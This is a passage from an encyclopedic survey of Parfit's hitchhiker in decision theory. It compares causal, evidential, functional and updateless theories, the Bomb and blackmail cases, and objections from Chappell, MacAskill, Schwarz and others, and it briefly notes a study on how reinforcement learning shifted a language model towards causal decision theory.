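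No published study seems to have tested language models on Parfit's hitchhiker. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment on a related problem, in which two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6 by scoring each of its answers against other answers from the same batch. Defectors never scored below their batch's average, so the model learned to defect. It also became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct theory. Training of this sort pushes a model towards CDT, whereas Yudkowsky expected a self-modifying agent to move away from it. The researchers also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, and each chose FDT 100 times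 out of 100. These stated opinions are weak evidence about what either model would do at the cash machine.

### Paying without FDT

FDT differs from CDT in two easily confused ways. An FDT agent counts logical dependence as well as causation, and she does not treat her observation as settled. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) separate these differences in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. They call a theory updateless if its followers choose a decision rule without first taking their observations into account, and work out what updateless versions of CDT and EDT recommend.

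| Theory | Transparent Newcomb problem | Prisoner's dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Defect |
| EDT | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT that takes observations as settled | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | Cooperate |

MacDermott and his colleagues do not discuss the hitchhiker, but its payoffs match those of the transparent problem, so updateless CDT and EDT agents should pay too. In the CDT case, whatever in the traveller's head makes her a payer or a refuser also shows in her face, so her decision rule has an ordinary causal effect on the driver. An updateless CDT agent chooses the rule with the best effects, and does not need subjunctive dependence to do so.

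The case therefore supports choosing by policy but does not single out FDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a policy would not be enough if the agent still treated her arrival in the city as settled, because paying would again look like a pure loss. Their table also complicates the claim that TDT agents pay. In it, an agent who treats her observation as settled takes both boxes even if she accounts for logical dependence. A TDT agent therefore pays only if, when she supposes that she refuses, she can also suppose that she never reached the city.

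In the game against a copy, an updateless CDT agent defects because one copy's policy does not cause the other's, while an FDT agent cooperates because of how it treats logic. Updateless EDT agents also cooperate, and MacDermott and his colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* grants that an updateless approach is exactly what someone needs if they simply want to maximise expected value by their initial beliefs, but warns that an agent whose initial beliefs are poor may do worse with it.

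### The missing theory of logical counterfactuals

FDT also has an unsolved problem that updateless CDT avoids. Topper (2020) explains it in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* with a decision function *f* that always finds the best action. If *b* is the best action in situation *x*, then *f*(*x*) = *b*, and no other output is logically possible. Yet to compare her options, the agent must ask what would happen if *f*(*x*) were some other action *c*, a supposition that philosophers call a counterpossible. This problem is easy to overlook in the hitchhiker because the description already specifies how the driver's prediction varies with the traveller's choice, whereas in general somebody has to supply the graph *G*.

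In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein named logical counterfactuals and policy selection as the two recent insights to build on. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that perhaps the largest open problem for FDT is how to work out the structure of subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment. Levinstein and Soares repeated in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of how to do this. MacDermott and his colleagues put it more strongly, writing that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could find out what they need to know.

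In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Abram Demski concludes that EDT gives the right counterfactuals, but he had not yet constructed a version that avoids the silly choices EDT agents make in some cases. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive verdicts. The Alignment Forum post *Operationalizing FDT* tries to define the missing logical operation, using the hitchhiker as an example. UDT's originator, Wei Dai, still called the metaphysics of logical counterfactuals "pretty unclear" in a comment quoted under *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. This gap is serious for FDT as a general theory but matters less for the hitchhiker, because an updateless CDT agent reaches the same answer through ordinary causation.

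### When an FDT agent keeps the money

The theories do not imply that rational agents keep their promises. If a kind driver takes every stranded traveller to town, paying costs $1,000 and gains nothing, so a selfish FDT agent keeps the money, whatever she promised. She also keeps it if the driver tries to read faces but does no better than chance, because paying is then worth −$500,500 and refusing −$500,000. In SilasBarta's version, an FDT agent pays Omega although she never promised anything.

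The same reasoning can also lead an agent not to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer whose computer program will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer runs the program only if he predicts that the victim will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, which makes them good targets. An FDT agent refuses even then, because the blackmailer rarely runs the program against people who would refuse. If he wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs her $900 on average, while being someone who pays would cost her $1,000. If the error rate is above 0.1%, she pays.

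## Objections to paying, and the replies

### A good disposition and a rational act

The argument for paying infers that the act of paying is rational from the fact that agents who pay do better than agents who refuse. Parfit rejected that inference, and the philosopher Richard Chappell (2010), in *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, used Parfit's arguments against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had written that a rational person never ends up envying someone else's "mere choices", and he thought two-boxers in Newcomb's problem do envy them. Chappell thinks they envy only the one-boxer's disposition. A two-boxer would most like to have that disposition while the predictor fills the box, and then take both boxes. Similarly, a refuser in the desert wants the driver to find her trustworthy, but she also wants to keep the $1,000.

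Chappell adds cases in which people clearly benefit from being irrational. A demon might scan people's brains and torture anyone who reasons too well, or someone might reward people for believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, though the reward would not make the argument any better.

One commenter replied that TDT and UDT are meant for situations where the outcome depends on what a person would do, not on why. The demon punishes a way of thinking, whatever acts it leads to, whereas the driver will take anyone who would pay. This is a good answer to the demon, but it does not cover Chappell's main example, adapted from Parfit's bomb and coconut. In that example Tom, a threat-fulfiller, makes his neighbour Joe shine his shoes until Joe takes a pill that turns him into a threat-ignorer. Tom sees the change and leaves Joe alone, but a mental glitch later makes Tom threaten him again,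 and both die.

Tom normally responds to what Joe would do, just as the driver responds to what the traveller would do, so TDT and UDT ought to handle the case. If Joe had some independent sign that Tom was malfunctioning, he could give in to threats caused by glitches and ignore all others. This would not encourage Tom, because a glitch does not depend on what Tom expects of Joe. Without such a sign, Joe cannot make the exception. If he gave in on the grounds that Tom threatens threat-ignorers only by mistake, and so this threat must be a mistake, the same reasoning would make him give in to every threat, and Tom would see that. The best policy then depends on how often Tom malfunctions, which Chappell does not specify. If malfunctions are rare enough, an updateless agent ignores the threat and dies.

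In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) keeps Chappell's distinction but also gives payers some credit. His "global CDT" assesses acts, characters and rules separately, each by its own effects. Keeping the money is then the right act at the cash machine, even though the right sort of person to be is one who pays. This is close to Parfit's view of what S implies, but MacAskill avoids the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

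### Success as the test of a theory

Preston Greene's doctoral dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), defends Yudkowsky's standard that one should judge a theory by how well its followers do. Greene calls ordinary agents "present-directed" because they choose whatever is best at the time of decision, and argues that this makes them needlessly unsuccessful when others can reliably predict them. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Greene treats the hitchhiker as equivalent to a Newcomb problem in which the agent can see the million. Greene instead proposes "inceptive maximization", in which an agent acts on the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. On this view, the traveller pays because paying was part of her best plan in the desert.

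Greene admits that this may seem bizarre and traces the disagreement to method. Most decision theorists start from principles that seem obvious, such as that only the present situation matters to a choice, and accept whatever results follow, whereas Greene starts from the results. Greene's model is reliabilism, a view in the theory of knowledge that assesses ways of forming beliefs by how reliably they lead to the truth. Greene likewise assesses ways of choosing by how reliably they produce what the agent values, given her beliefs. Greene also predicts that, with enough time and varied enough surroundings, people will move towards norms that meet this standard because the alternatives have unpleasant results.

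Critics object that "success" can mean several things. Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, which a philosophy journal had rejected. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, he notes, people who see the million dollars and take both boxes do better than those who see it and take only one. By the same measure, travellers who refuse to pay after reaching town are $1,000 richer than those who pay. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets that far. Schwarz thinks counting this is reasonable, but he prefers to ask how a theory does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on that test, though he admits he cannot prove that it is the better test.

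Which theory does best also depends on the environment. MacAskill notes that nobody should want their child to follow FDT in a world that burns its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, replies that a CDT agent can equally claim to get the most utility that her acts cause. Anthony DiGiovanni objects more generally that performance cannot settle which theory to adopt, because the theories disagree about what counts as performing better.

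*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) contains a proof that a theory called PDT has the best average performance of any decision theory. The proof assumes that agents have correct models of their situation and that their decision theory affects their utility only through their acts. Parfit's hitchhiker seems to violate the second assumption, because the driver responds to how the traveller makes decisions before she has a chance to pay.

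### Bomb

Once in town, the traveller knows that she is safe and knows the payoff of each act. MacAskill holds that someone who is certain of her situation and of the payoffs should take the highest one, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Anyone who accepts this principle must conclude that the traveller should keep the money. MacAskill defends the principle with a case in which breaking it looks much worse.

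In Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because she predicted Right. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

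CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left and burns. Taking Right costs $100, and a policy of taking Left has an expected loss of one trillion-trillionth of the value she places on her life, so Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. Schwarz gives a milder example, in which a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would save someone from ruin, and an FDT agent refuses to pay. He calls the recommendation "insane", but concedes that this is not much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

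Abram Demski defends taking Left in a comment on MacAskill's post. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that one should judge agents by how they do across all the situations the problem can produce. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, so Demski thinks he is entitled to count the cases without a bomb. MacAskill had objected that judging by prior expectations leads to silly choices. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus would still have to choose avocado after tasting both and finding that she preferred hummus. Demski answers that, even by her original expectations, her best policy is to eat whichever she turns out to like. Choosing by policy therefore usually gives the same result as choosing by what one has learned, but not in cases such as Bomb and the transparent boxes.

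Another commenter points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, a UDT agent who does see one can infer that the predictor has made a mistake, and she takes Right. The problem remains if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

Some defenders reply that the agent may be the simulation, in which case taking Left does her no harm and saves the real person $100. Bentham's Bulldog answers that he knows he is conscious, that the simulation need not be, and that a selfish simulation would not care about the real person. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his post responds that if agents can tell they are not simulations, that difference could affect their choices and make the simulation a poor predictor of them. Even if the argument works in Bomb, it does not help with a driver who reads faces, because he creates no simulated traveller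 who might be the one at the cash machine.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) retells Bomb as a ransomware attack. The predictor becomes an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay $100, because attacking a company that refuses costs him money. A company that never pays is rarely attacked, but it loses its data if he misjudges it. On this account, critics of FDT judge the one bad outcome, while defenders judge the policy. The retelling makes refusal easier to understand, but does so by giving the predictor a motive that MacAskill's predictor lacks.

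The hitchhiker and Bomb both require the agent to accept a loss she could avoid, but they differ in more than the size of that loss. Bentham's Bulldog describes a case between the two. Everyone falls into a deep sleep, and a 99.9% accurate predictor wakes only those it predicts will cut off one of their legs thirty years later, when doing so achieves nothing.

| | Hitchhiker | Bomb | Severed leg |
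|---|---|---|---|
| Loss the FDT agent accepts | $1,000 | Her life | A leg |
| What the policy is for | Surviving the desert | Saving $100 | Waking up |
| How often someone with the policy faces the loss | 99 times in 100 | Once in a trillion trillion | 999 times in 1,000 |
| Is she better off for having had the policy? | Yes | No | Yes, if waking is worth more than the leg |

The traveller who pays is alive because she is someone who would pay, and such people normally have to pay the fare. The agent who takes Left is in the one situation where her policy has failed, and she dies by following a plan meant to save $100. If the predictor were perfect, the traveller would still reach the cash machine, but an agent who would take Left would never see the bomb. Someone could therefore accept Gauthier's later test, which is whether a person is better off than if she had never given the assurance,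 and pay the driver but take Right.

That does not justify Guaranteed Payoffs, which also forbids paying in the hitchhiker case. It also does not address the case of the severed leg, where the agent has gained from her policy but keeping to it still seems mad to many people. People may therefore be willing to pay the driver partly because $1,000 is a bearable loss.

A more general view of rationality also supports the claim that only the present choice counts. The MIT philosopher Brian Hedden, profiled in *Using reason, again and again* (Dizikes 2026), thinks rationality belongs to a "time slice" of a person, not to the person over a whole life. If so, the traveller in town need not defer to what she would have wanted in the desert.

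*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) tries to settle the dispute by giving up the word "rational". It proposes that readers make a "great commitment" now to act in future as they would have wanted to precommit. A traveller who has done this cannot bring herself to leave the cash machine without paying, even though she thinks paying is irrational. In the post, she also takes the bomb, out of loyalty to her past self. Parfit could have accepted most of this account of the hitchhiker, since it treats paying as an irrational act that comes from a useful disposition.

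Schwarz argues in a later blog post that binding oneself in this sense turns one's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. If he is right, the benefits of commitment are irrelevant to what a traveller who can still decide should do. A follower of CDT raises a related complaint in a comment on the LessWrong copy of Bentham's Bulldog's post. He says that defenders of FDT let an agent bind herself by deciding to follow FDT, but often assume that a CDT agent cannot bind herself psychologically, and he asks why only the FDT agent gets this option.

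### Whether a face-reader runs the traveller's decision function

An FDT agent pays because she thinks the driver's judgement depends on the output of her decision function. MacAskill points out that people can often predict a choice without running anything like the chooser's algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, or might paint a box in the agent's favourite colour. FDT would apparently treat these links as mere correlations, so an FDT agent should take both boxes. A driver who relies on a blush or a tone of voice seems closer to these predictors than to one who runs the agent's algorithm.

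*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by assuming that agent and predictor both depend on the agent's decision procedure, but that assumption is in dispute when the driver reads faces. The current text of Yudkowsky's wiki entry has a better answer. While talking to the driver, the traveller uses a model of her future decision procedure to work out what she will do in town. If the procedure leads to paying, so does her model of it, and she can truthfully say she will pay. The driver only has to see whether she believes what she says. The shared computation therefore runs in the traveller's own head, once in the desert and once in town, and its result in the desert affects her face through ordinary causes.

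This works only if she predicts her choice by something like the reasoning she will later use to make it. If she says yes only because she thinks of herself as honest, she isn't running her decision function, just as someone guessing from her nationality wouldn't be. Topper instead models a disposition that influences both the driver's prediction and the traveller's choice. That describes human beings better, but the prediction and the choice can have a common cause without sharing a computation.

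MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about when two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. Whether the two run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means in that country. He adds that predictors can vary by tiny steps from a crude physical cause to a full simulation, so at some point a trivial change would switch the FDT agent from taking two boxes to taking one. Neal makes a similar challenge with a series of cases. In the first, a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. In the second, the lesion affects the rule by which people decide. The last is Newcomb's problem. Neal thinks even FDT should favour smoking in the second case, and asks opponents of CDT where in the series they start to disagree with it.

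*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* avoids the question of when algorithms are really the same. Its agent starts with the CDT choice and departs from it only if she can find, test and exploit a match between her decision process and something else in the world. Relabelling the outputs doesn't prevent a match, so the two calculators still match. On this view, the sudden switch occurs where a usable match appears. The consequence for the hitchhiker is awkward, because this agent usually takes both boxes when the predictor is a shrewd human who goes by gut feeling. In the desert, her best option may be to make herself genuinely willing to pay by concentrating on her gratitude to the driver. She then pays because her motives have changed, and a follower of CDT can also recommend changing them.

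Bentham's Bulldog develops the objection with two predictors who always agree. One checks for a gene that goes with two-boxing 99.9% of the time, and the other runs a simulation that errs in exactly the same cases. He says an FDT agent must treat them differently, which seems absurd. A commenter answers that such a simulation would follow the gene and not the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent would take two boxes in both cases. By that standard, an FDT hitchhiker's decision depends on whether the driver's reading would have changed if the hitchhiker had reasoned differently. A blush caused by knowing that one is lying meets this condition. If the driver went by the shape of people's jaws, an FDT agent would keep the money.

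Some recent work tries to avoid logical counterfactuals. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) links an agent's beliefs about her own policy to her beliefs about others who work similarly, so her choice is evidence about theirs. But the framework is essentially a form of EDT, so it gives the traveller no reason to pay once she can see the city.

### Reputation, repeated dealings and evolution

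A commenter named Perplexed complained under Chappell's post that LessWrong was inventing new decision theories to handle impossible situations. He wanted to replace the one-off story with repeated games, or games in which onlookers might deal with the traveller later. Asked what he would do, he said he would pay, joking that he often got stranded in deserts and wanted the driver to spread word of his honesty.

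Reputation explains much of why real people pay, but adding it changes the problem. If the driver will tell others, paying has future benefits and a CDT agent pays too. The hitchhiker is useful for comparing theories because it excludes such benefits. The case also doesn't need a superbeing. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* offers it as an answer to people who find Newcomb's problem contrived, and Perplexed himself later called it an admirable teaching tool, unlike Newcomb's problem. In another commenter's modern version, the driver looks up the traveller's name and finds an old comment saying that she would refuse to pay.

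*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a formal argument for keeping even a one-off contract that nobody enforces. The argument relies on resolute choice, the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea that an agent can rationally carry out a plan she has adopted. It shows that strong forms of exploitation are irrational, but institutions may still be needed to make full compliance more rational than partial compliance, such as a traveller handing over only part of the fare.

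Evolution may help explain why people would pay strangers they will never meet again. In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, SilasBarta compares natural selection to Omega. Minds that refuse to give something up for a benefit they have already received do not get through such "Parfitian filters", so the survivors are minds that pay. They feel they should pay even when they can name no future benefit, and SilasBarta suggests that this is where moral intuitions come from. A survivor who pays Omega might care about Omega's welfare, or she might care only about her own but have a decision theory that got her through the filter. He prefers the second explanation because it assumes less.

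He extends the idea to parents, who exist only because their ancestors cared for their children. The analogy is weak, since a mother's care for her child doesn't affect whether she herself was born. Schwarz uses a similar case against FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so he has children. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that perfect prediction leads to an endless regress of fathers, and Schwarz answered that he had meant the prediction to be imperfect. One can pay the driver without accepting this result. An updateless CDT agent pays because her policy affects the driver, but she has no such reason to have children, because her policy does not affect her father.

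A commenter under SilasBarta's post attributed paying to a dislike of breaking promises. The commenter thought evolution had given us this dislike, along with our skill at spotting liars, without changing our decision theory. Schwarz takes a similar view. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, he would use CDT and make the agent care about others. This explains human behaviour, but Yudkowsky and Soares's problem excludes such motives.

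SilasBarta says the two explanations of why the survivor pays fit the same observations, but his theory and the commenter's predict different behaviour in other cases. On his theory, a selfish mind with the right decision theory would pay Omega without having promised anything, and would keep the money if a kind driver would have rescued her anyway. On the commenter's, someone with an aversion to breaking promises would pay the kind driver if she had promised to, but without a promise she might feel that she owed Omega nothing. Most people would probably feel bound to pay the kind driver, which favours the commenter's explanation.
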